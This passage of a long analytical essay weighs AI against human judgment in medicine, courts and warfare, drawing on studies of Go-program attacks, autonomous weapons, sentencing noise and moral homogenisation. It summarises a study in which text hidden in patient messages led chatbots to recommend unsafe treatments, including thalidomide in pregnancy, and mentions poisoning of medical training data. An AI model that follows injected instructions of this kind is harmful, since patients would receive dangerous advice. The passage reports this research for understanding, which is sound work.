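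The attack also beat other superhuman programs that the attackers hadn't trained against. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project site, lists five, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Buying a Go program from a different supplier would therefore have given little protection.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training, and KataGo learned to defeat the original attackers. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One of them won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, compared with the original attacker's 97% against the undefended program at the same level of search, meaning how many possible continuations KataGo explores before it moves. When KataGo searched 16 times as much, the new attacker's win rate fell to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, the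 researchers' own summary. The defence had therefore made attacks considerably harder. But after the developer added the new attacks to the training too, the researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even at the higher level of search.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search, after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. In the other, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it was still vulnerable to the original type of attack.

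Most of the successful attacks were variations on one trick. Tseng and colleagues say that a person can easily explain to a novice how to defend against it, but KataGo kept failing when the pattern on the board changed slightly. If that is typical, humans may quickly make fewer errors on attacked cases once someone warns them, while AI may need to learn each variation separately.

A Go program should be relatively easy to defend, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves and KataGo's ordinary play is already superhuman. But the attackers could play unlimited games against a copy of KataGo, with no penalty for losing. An army wouldn't deliberately give its enemies that opportunity, though they may gain it by capturing weapons. These results show that strong average performance doesn't make a system robust, but they concern programs from 2024 or earlier and don't show that building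 a robust one is impossible.

### Manipulated medical advice and altered roads

Medical advice can be a contested setting even when the patient is not an adversary, because someone else may profit from bad advice, for example by selling a useless remedy. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models in simulated conversations with patients, half of which had hidden text added to the patient's messages. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 ordinary ones (3.7%).

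These rates are close to the invented AI error rates in the worked example. If they held for real patients, manipulating 5% of conversations would raise the overall error rate from 3.7% to 8.2%. They probably don't hold, because the researchers chose 12 situations in which a particular bad recommendation was possible and repeated each one three times per model.

Larger models did no better in a small additional test from October 2025. The researchers tried to get GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. They succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, while the models never gave that advice in 15 ordinary conversations. Newer models may be better at resisting such attempts.

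The study had no human baseline. A doctor who received forged guidelines might also be fooled, though doctors should recognize the danger of thalidomide. Someone who can secretly change a patient's messages can probably change the replies too, and could then give dangerous advice in the name of any chatbot or doctor, however careful. The result is more worrying for systems that read documents from many sources, since an attacker might get text into one of those documents without controlling the conversation.

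An attacker can also corrupt the data before a model is trained on it. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers put false medical information into a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. Every developer who used the same dataset could end up with the same fault.

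Attacks on driverless cars have gone much further in experiments than on the road. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that small changes to a stop sign could make image-recognition software misread it. But Waymo's robotaxis also use laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, so they don't depend on one image. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis with everyday objects, which blocked traffic but didn't make the cars drive dangerously. Waymo's safety record should already include any crashes caused by interference, so interference hasn't cancelled the company's advantage over human drivers so far. The record can't show what would happen if a capable group seriously tried to cause crashes.

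People can sabotage roads for human drivers too. In 1996 three teenagers in Florida drove through a junction where the stop sign was missing, and a truck hit and killed them. Prosecutors blamed vandals. A car with a stored map of stop signs might have stopped.

### Bribes, threats and decoys

The 10% error rate for humans under attack was invented, and opponents have often caused a much higher rate. Two judges in Pennsylvania took $2.8 million in a scheme that sent children to private detention centres. The Sicilian Mafia murdered judges who prosecuted its members, partly to frighten others. In 1944 the Allies used dummy tanks and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main invasion of France would come at Calais, and the Germans kept troops there for weeks after the Normandy landings.

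Adversaries can't bribe or threaten software, but they can bribe or threaten the people who build, update and operate it. Bribing one engineer with access to a whole fleet could gain an adversary more than bribing a hundred guards. Deception works on both machines and people, though often by different means. A dummy tank that fools a pilot may not fool a heat sensor, and an image that fools software may look like meaningless noise to a pilot.

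If opponents could make humans err in half of the attacked cases instead of a tenth, the break-even point in the worked example would rise from about 5% to about 9%. Human vulnerability to attack therefore strengthens the case for AI, but only modestly if AI fails in 90% of attacked cases. Reducing the AI's error rate under attack from 90% to 30%, while the human rate stays at a tenth, would strengthen the case more, raising the break-even point to about 17%.

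Human inspectors also have defences that an error rate doesn't capture. They differ, so a lie that works on one may not work on the next. They notice that somebody is trying to deceive them, and can warn colleagues. An attacker can query a chatbot thousands of times without arousing suspicion unless its developer monitors for this, as developers increasingly do. People and machines together might be harder to fool than either alone, if an attack on one doesn't also work on the other.

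### AI-assisted targeting so far

Nobody has published a measured comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers like the ones between Waymo and human drivers. The closest is an analysis of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect people and vehicles in video from drones and other sensors. Maven helps people find targets and decide what to attack, but it doesn't fire weapons itself.

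*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian deaths increased after the American military introduced Maven, and that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a version of the analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, focuses on Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017.

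The increase in deaths is evidence against the confident claim that AI has already made war safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven was the cause. In 2017 the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, which could have raised deaths without any AI. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the others.

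Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. Suppose AI halves civilian deaths per strike, from 0.4 to 0.2, but finds targets so quickly that an army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100. Civilian deaths then rise from 40 to 60, so Arkin's inference from fewer mistakes to fewer civilian deaths fails. He counts faster targeting among the military benefits of autonomy.

One strike shows how better detection can lead to a wrongful death. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected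 his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven made no error, because there was a vehicle. The error was to treat the two men in it as a threat. A test of how well Maven detects vehicles would have counted this as a success, although the men would probably have lived if nobody had noticed them. Such a test uses detection as a proxy for telling fighters from everyone else, which is the ability that matters.

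People also choose how much evidence is enough to make someone a target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said Lavender gave people scores and the army decided how high a score made someone a target. A check of a sample had found that about 10% of those marked were marked in error. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The officers also said commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts.

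If the officers' account is accurate, a better algorithm could have reduced the 10%, but it would not have changed how many civilian deaths were permitted. Humans made that moral decision before the software marked anyone.

The war with Iran raised these questions again in 2026. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer believes a strike on a school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This opinion doesn't establish that AI chose the school as a target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it. If they are right, human approval of each target may be a weak check.

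### Is doing better than soldiers enough?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of Arkin, accepts in *Robots and respect* (2016) that robots might become more reliable than people at recognising warships, tanks or aircraft in an area with few civilians. He is much more sceptical about fighting among civilians. A man with a rifle may be carrying it as a matter of honour. A soldier lying still may be waiting in ambush, or he may be too badly wounded to fight, which would make attacking him illegal. How many civilian deaths an attack can justify depends on what it would achieve and on what the army could do instead.

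Sparrow thought in 2016 that such judgments would require human-level AI. Software has since become far better at recognising objects and reasoning about context, which weakens his objection. But the objection is still strong when an enemy is trying to fool the software. Soldiers have long hidden tanks and dressed as civilians, and they would have good reason to look for whatever makes a robot mistake one thing for another.

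Sparrow also rejects Arkin's "better than soldiers" standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow argues that the right standard for protecting civilians is perfection, and that Arkin's makes sense only to someone who cares about nothing except the number of deaths.

Sparrow is right about the soldier, but a government choosing between a force that will kill two civilians and one that will kill three isn't making an excuse when it sends the first. Someone who believes that every civilian has a right not to be killed can also prefer fewer violations of that right. Sparrow's argument does count against treating the lower death toll as permission to send a force, since the force that kills fewer civilians may still be one that nobody should send.

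A villager might prefer to face the more accurate weapon. Sparrow considers a similar argument, that civilians might consent to robots because the alternative is worse. He replies that their consent is close to coerced, since an army is in effect telling them to accept the risk from its robots or face its soldiers. That is a good reason not to treat their agreement as justifying the attack, but their preference is still evidence about which option is worse for them if the army is coming anyway.

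### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's deeper objection would apply even to a robot that never hit the wrong target. He takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel the idea that people must treat their enemies as persons, even in war. A soldier can shoot an enemy and still treat him as a person if he recognises him as a combatant and would have held fire had the man been a civilian or surrendered. When a robot selects the target, Sparrow says, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die. The wrong lies in how one person treats another, so this objection differs from the one that a machine can't act for the right reasons.

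Sparrow himself raises the objection that the robot is only a tool. The officer who launches it does the killing, just as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building kills people whose names he will never know. A landmine, too, kills whoever steps on it. If the laws of war allow a respectful relationship across a thousand kilometres, it is hard to see why a robot would destroy it.

Sparrow gives two answers. The first is that the tool reply fits badly with supporters' praise for these weapons, because the more complex the decisions a robot makes by itself, the less its attack expresses the officer's intentions. The second is that respect depends partly on shared understandings of what an action means. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots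 that kill people, and he interprets this hostility as a feeling that sending one treats people "like vermin".

The second answer has two weaknesses. Survey respondents who say they dislike killer robots may be worried about malfunctions, and more reliable robots would remove that objection. Shared understandings also change, and people may get used to robots as they got used to missiles. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case much weaker than critics of these weapons would like, though he thinks it is still strong enough to support a ban.

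Even if he is right, his objection conflicts with Arkin's argument. Respect in Sparrow's sense is owed to everyone, including enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow an army to kill, while fewer errors would mainly benefit civilians. If robots did kill half as many civilians, a ban would protect the dignity of enemy soldiers but let more civilians die, and many people would find that hard to accept. Nobody has shown that robots would do this, so the objection is easier to uphold for now. It belongs under premise 6 because respect has moral weight and could be lost even when errors fall.

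### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap exists when something does a serious wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it sometimes makes such mistakes. The commander ordered a lawful attack and couldn't have predicted that the weapon would attack these soldiers. The weapon selected the target, but it makes no sense to punish a weapon. Sparrow made this argument in 2007, on the grounds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death.

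Arkin replies that robots aren't moral agents, so the law should treat them like any other weapon, and a human must always bear responsibility for their use. Scientists, manufacturers, politicians and commanders could all be liable. Governments can make such a rule, but it might not be fair to convict a commander of a war crime for something he neither intended nor could have foreseen.

A better reply is that the commander is responsible for the risk he took. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can't escape blame by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. If a commander sends a weapon among civilians knowing that it might attack the wrong people, he has done something wrong that he could have avoided. If the risk was small and worth taking, he may have done nothing wrong, but then he is like the careful driver who kills a child. Human decisions also cause deaths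 for which nobody is to blame.

Sparrow now puts less weight on the responsibility gap. In *Robots and respect* he says that his argument has been controversial, and he suspects that it depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than many planned weapons would meet. A weapon with no agency may simply carry out its commander's intentions.

These replies don't resolve the practical worry. A commander who can blame the software and a manufacturer who can blame the commander have less reason to prevent the next mistake. A responsibility gap may therefore cause errors as well as being unjust to the victims. But keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee accountability. The military denied Barakat's claim even though a human commander had ordered the attack on his vehicle.

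### The talks in Geneva

Sparrow wants an international treaty that bans autonomous weapons as evil in themselves. Arkin thinks a ban would be premature and probably unenforceable, but he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he says he wouldn't oppose a decision by the international community to remove them from the battlefield.

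United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed doing so before a week-long conference in Geneva in November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead extended discussions for two years. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

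The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of these countries can block an agreement. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

Countries that want a ban on AI weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. A ban without them would leave two of the leading developers of AI weapons free to continue, and neither has to publish the error rates needed to test Arkin's claim.

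## The loss of diverse human judgment

Sparrow worries that people would lose a form of respect even if robots killed fewer civilians. They might also lose variety in judgment, because thousands of judges, nurses and soldiers decide in somewhat different ways, while copies of one AI system decide alike. Premise 6, that replacing people sacrifices nothing else of moral weight, is false if this variety does some good that an error rate doesn't measure. People's separate mistakes may cancel out, someone may refuse to take part in a wrong, and people with unpopular moral views may eventually persuade everyone else. But variety also does harm, and the clearest evidence comes from the courts.

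### Noise as injustice

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical. In a 1981 study, about 200 American judges read the same 16 invented cases. They agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three, according to the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*. Kahneman (2021) reports in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* that the average sentence was seven years and that two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

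In *Noise*, a summary of their book with Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call variation in judges' decisions "a source of error as well as injustice". Some judges are harsher than others overall, and the same judge may decide differently on different days. Often the largest source of variation is that judges rank cases differently. One may be especially hard on repeat offenders, and another on people who hurt vulnerable victims. Sibony and Sunstein accept that these differences reflect the judges' values, but a defendant has no say in which judge he gets.

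Limiting judges' discretion seems to have reduced disparities in sentencing. A 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing guidelines for federal judges, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. *Big Brains* cites a study in which harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than other judges did under the mandatory guidelines, and about twice that under the advisory ones. The gap in sentences between Black and White offenders convicted of the same crime also widened, which is hard to defend as mercy.

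Software can remove noise by giving the same answer to the same file, although some language models fail to do even that. It can still be biased. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, acknowledges that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination. The usual formula for combining the two kinds of error is

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose 1,000 offenders each deserve five years in prison. Judges give half of them three years and the other half seven, so the bias is 0, the noise is 2 and the mean squared error is 4. Software gives everyone six years, for a mean squared error of 1. The software is also fairer between offenders and doesn't release anyone early. But both systems impose a total of 1,000 undeserved years in prison, which the judges spread over 500 people and the software over all 1,000.

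### Errors that cancel

Errors cancel out only when several people judge the same case and someone combines their answers. If one defendant gets a prison sentence two years too long and another gets one two years too short, both still serve the wrong sentence.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much this can help. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each errs with probability $e$, which is below one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong with probability

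$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

Suppose judges err independently, each with probability $e < 1/2$. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that a majority of them errs falls towards zero as the number of judges grows. For three judges, this probability is $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$. If each judge errs 10% of the time, the majority errs in $3(0.01)(0.9) + 0.001 = 2.8\%$ of cases. Three copies of a model that errs 5% of the time all give the same answer, so their majority still errs in 5% of cases. The panel of judges therefore errs less often than the model, even though the model errs half as often as any one judge.

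Everything depends on independence, which people easily misunderstand. *Independence Revisited* explains that a lack of contact between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. What matters is that, once the right answer is fixed, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Three judges who never meet can still all believe the same forged document. Suppose this kind of evidence misleads all three in 5% of cases, and they err independently in the rest, often enough to keep each judge's total at 10%:

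| Who votes | Error rate of each | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent judges | 10% | 2.8% |
| Three judges whom the same evidence sometimes misleads | 10% | 5.8% |
| Three copies of one model | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three models with independent errors | 5% | 0.7% |

The panel's advantage over the model disappears once shared evidence misleads the judges in about 4% of cases. Adding more judges to the second panel would bring its error rate closer to 5% but never below it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate independence, and they prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Their later paper, *Jury Theorems* (2016), describes a tension between independence and competence. Legal training, for example, makes judges more accurate but also teaches them the same mistakes.

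The last row of the table would be the best option if it were available, but different companies' models share many errors. Replacing people with AI loses the chance for their errors to cancel out on juries and appeal panels, but not in most bail hearings and much of triage, where one person decides alone.

Voting can also make errors more likely. If each judge has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three judges is wrong 65% of the time. On a moral question that most of a society gets wrong, a panel will tend to outvote the one judge who gets it right.

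### Dissent that stops a wrong

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of the Soviet satellite warning system when it reported five incoming American missiles. *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (WGBH, 2017) quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, as saying that protocol required Petrov to report the warning up the chain of command. Petrov decided it was a false alarm, because he had been trained to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed too few, and because he didn't fully trust the new system. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such errors had failed.

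Petrov described "a funny feeling in my gut", but his reasons were good. Suppose that in 100,000 nights there would be one real attack and 100 false alarms. An alarm would then be real about 1% of the time. If only one real attack in ten would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show this few, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Software could do this calculation too, so the case doesn't show that only a human could have avoided the error. It shows the value of a second judgment that doesn't depend on the same sensor and program as the first, which a copy of the warning software would not have provided.

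It's also unclear how close the world came to war, because Petrov's superiors would have had to believe a warning from him and decide to retaliate. Still, he told the BBC that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it", according to a document in the National Security Archive.

Other refusals have stopped wrongs. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead over a street meeting, even after the judge locked the jurors up without food. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

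But dissent also protects wrongdoers. In 1955 an all-white Mississippi jury acquitted two men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and a few months later the men told a magazine that they had killed him. In March 1920 leaders of the German army refused to fire on troops who were seizing Berlin, and the elected government fled. Famous refusals are a biased sample because people celebrate the ones that ended well, and few would remember Petrov as a hero if the missiles had been real.

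Whether dissent does more good than harm depends on how often dissenters are right and how serious each kind of mistake is, so examples of dissent preventing a disaster aren't enough to settle it. The case for dissent is strongest when acting can't be undone but waiting can. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a missile warning was real. Wrongly calling it false might have weakened his country's ability to retaliate, but wrongly calling it real might have helped start a nuclear war. Rules that require unanimous juries reflect a similar asymmetry, since one juror can block a conviction but can't impose one.

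Suppose a general orders 100 soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one refuses, but on average 95 obey. Now suppose the general has 100 robots running the same software, which refuses such orders 90% of the time. The crowd is much safer, because all 100 robots usually refuse. But in the other 10% of cases they all obey, and there is no dissenter to warn the crowd or testify afterwards. The soldiers are more likely to prevent the killing if one refusal is enough, but the robots are more likely to prevent it if ninety are needed.

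Whoever controls the software can also change the 90% figure. A ruler who wants obedient soldiers has to persuade or frighten thousands of people, some of whom may reveal his plans. With robots, he may need only a few engineers. This seems the strongest reason to value human variety in armies and police forces, and it applies even if the robots have behaved better than soldiers on every order so far.

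### Fixing present mistakes

People used to burn women as witches, and judges approved. John Kay (2021), an economist who reviewed *Noise*, says this ended partly because of better science and partly because of a growing moral sense that burning anyone is wrong. He argues that the common law follows precedent but can also evolve, and that this is one reason algorithms won't replace judges.

AI might stop this evolution. Suppose a court in 1780 trained software on its judges' rulings about enslaved people who sued for freedom. If the judges had rejected 90% of similar claims, software that always gave the most likely ruling would reject all of them. It would agree with the judges 90% of the time, and the few judges who had granted claims would look like a source of error. The next version, trained on the software's own rulings, would have no granted claims to learn from.

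*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The models matched people well when people agreed with one another. When people were almost evenly split, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, and the models often gave the same answer nearly every time. The models also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Giving the models typical human value profiles widened the range, so the narrowness can be reduced.

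Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what happens if people then learn from AI and AI learns from people. In their model, $N-1$ people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. The system gives each person's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the system's opinion a weight of $\lambda_2$. People treat what it tells them as fresh evidence, although part of it is their own opinion coming back. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

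$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. But the people in this model never talk to one another or notice that they are counting the same evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions could have the opposite effect.

They also looked for the effect in 837,989 chatbot conversations involving 167,062 users. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages tended to fall after the chatbot switched to a new version. But over the whole period, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence, which seems right.

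The main reply to this worry is that a system trained on present judgments can reason beyond them. The writings of 1780 included arguments against slavery, and many people who accepted slavery also believed that kidnapping was wrong. A system that noticed this contradiction might have reached the right answer before most judges did. Lu expects a superintelligence to be good at this kind of reasoning. Developers can also retrain a model in months, while a judge may hold the same opinions for forty years. Change can also be for the worse, and a system that preserved the legal equality that German Jews had in 1930 would have been better than the judges who followed.

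This reply shows that AI need not lock in present views, but a problem with incentives remains. If the software of 1780 had started freeing people, its owners would probably have recorded a rise in the error rate and corrected it. A judge who disagreed could publish her reasons and stay on the bench. AI could help in the same way only if its developers treated some of its disagreements with them as possible discoveries, and Lu worries that people might be unable to recognise such discoveries.

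### How alike the answers are

Moral change also depends on the public, so it matters whether AI makes everyone think alike. The best-known evidence that models resemble one another is from 2025. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

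*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) points out that that last comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above that threshold two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But no humans answered the requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, and many people might do the same.

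A study of moral judgments does include people. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral questions to five people, three of whom answered each one, and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI:

| Agreement on | Among people | Among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Which moral principles make an act wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 |
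| Which moral principles bear on an excuse | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The last two rows show how far the chosen principles overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical choices. The models' verdicts were barely more alike than people's, but their stated reasons were much more alike. Comparing only the verdicts would miss most of this difference, which could matter in a new kind of case, where people with different reasons would start to disagree and the models might not. Five people are too few to represent humanity, though, and a more varied group would probably have disagreed more.

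*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) makes the further claim that people become more alike by using these models, because the models favour common ways of writing and reasoning and users absorb them. The strongest evidence concerns style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that when language models polished people's writing, the variation in its complexity fell by 21–50%, although the meaning mostly survived by the paper's measure.

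*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can change the meaning of what people write. In one example, a student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, and a model that was supposed to fix only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. In an experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on a model to write about whether money brings happiness produced nearly 70% more essays that were neutral on the question. But they chose to rely on it, and people without strong opinions may be more likely to let a model write for them.

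Experiments on opinions themselves have had mixed results. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each chatbot moved people towards its own view. The two groups ended up 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations apart, and were still 0.5 to 0.7 apart two weeks later. Part of the lasting effect may be due to memory, because the later test used the same dilemmas. The result suggests that chatbots with different principles can make people's opinions less alike, but opinions would narrow if everyone used the same chatbot.

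In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), group discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group by 0.56 points when people first prepared with AI-guided reflection, by 0.45 when they prepared with a static version, and by 0.37 when they did neither. Individuals changed their minds by about the same amount in all three conditions. The extra agreement could mean that people understood one another better or that the AI steered them toward the same view, and we can't tell which from the size of the change.

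### When variation carries information

Some variation in human judgment is pure noise. *Big Brains* mentions a study of a million and a half judicial decisions in which judges were harsher after the local football team lost, and another study in which applicants were less likely to get asylum on hot days. Neither football results nor the weather has any bearing on what a just decision would be. If a judge decides differently when she sees the same file again, and can't say what changed her mind, the difference is almost certainly noise.

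Variation in judgment is informative when it comes from something others could examine and learn from. One judge may have noticed that a witness was frightened. Another may think the law is too harsh on young offenders, and give reasons that eventually persuade a higher court. The disagreement must also reach someone who can act on it. If a thousand judges give different sentences and nobody compares them, the differences are unfair to defendants and do nothing to improve the law.

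Even useful disagreement among judges doesn't justify giving different sentences to people in the same position. A defendant who serves 3.5 extra years is harmed so that the legal system can learn. Courts can often learn the same things with less harm by having several judges consider a hard question, publishing the dissents, and then applying one answer to everyone until someone overturns it. Software could apply that answer more consistently than judges do, while people keep arguing about whether it is right. Courts could also repeat the 1981 study every few years without harming anyone, because its 16 offenders were fictional.

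## Human review as a remedy

Many people who doubt the argument from fewer errors accept a compromise in which software recommends or decides and a person checks the result. If checking works, the other objections are much weaker. A reviewer could notice an unusual patient, a doctored image or an unjust sentence, and step in before anyone was harmed.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose triage software rates a man as fit to wait. A nurse who sees only the software's input and its rating has little to add. She can help if she has information the software lacks, such as that he is grey and sweating. She also needs time to look at him, the skill to recognise a heart attack, and the authority to move him up the queue. Her mistakes must also differ from the software's, because if both overlook the same unusual heart attacks, her review won't help the patients who most need it.

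Human review can fail if even one condition is missing. Waymo's remote staff ran short of time during the San Francisco blackout. The worker in Michigan could have kept a Waymo waiting behind a school bus, but misjudged whether the bus's signals were on.

### Judges with risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies for their risk of reoffending. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the offender out of jail or prison, but the judge still decided. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, although judges followed fewer than half of the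 recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared how outcomes changed for offenders whom the policy covered and for those it didn't. Judges locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before, but more of those they locked up had high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they got high scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It rose by 4. Someone who cares only about preventing crime will think the judges overrode good predictions, while someone who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old will think they corrected a recommendation that left out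 something morally important. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies, including the New York bail simulation, counted some of this kind of deliberate leniency as bad prediction. In their published article (2024), they add that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

When judges used their discretion, they were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Albright (2023) found a similar pattern in bail decisions, where lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

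Virginia didn't choose at random which judges saw scores, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, did something close to that. At bail hearings there, a judge either releases a defendant on a promise to return or requires cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. The counts in the 2024 draft of their paper give these figures:

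| | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and tool disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool more often after seeing its recommendation, but didn't become significantly more accurate. An error means releasing someone who went on to miss court or commit a crime, or requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither. Selective labels are a problem here too, but random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would misbehave if released. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, she must have required bail from more of them. Researchers can therefore compare the error rates of the two groups, but can't measure either rate.

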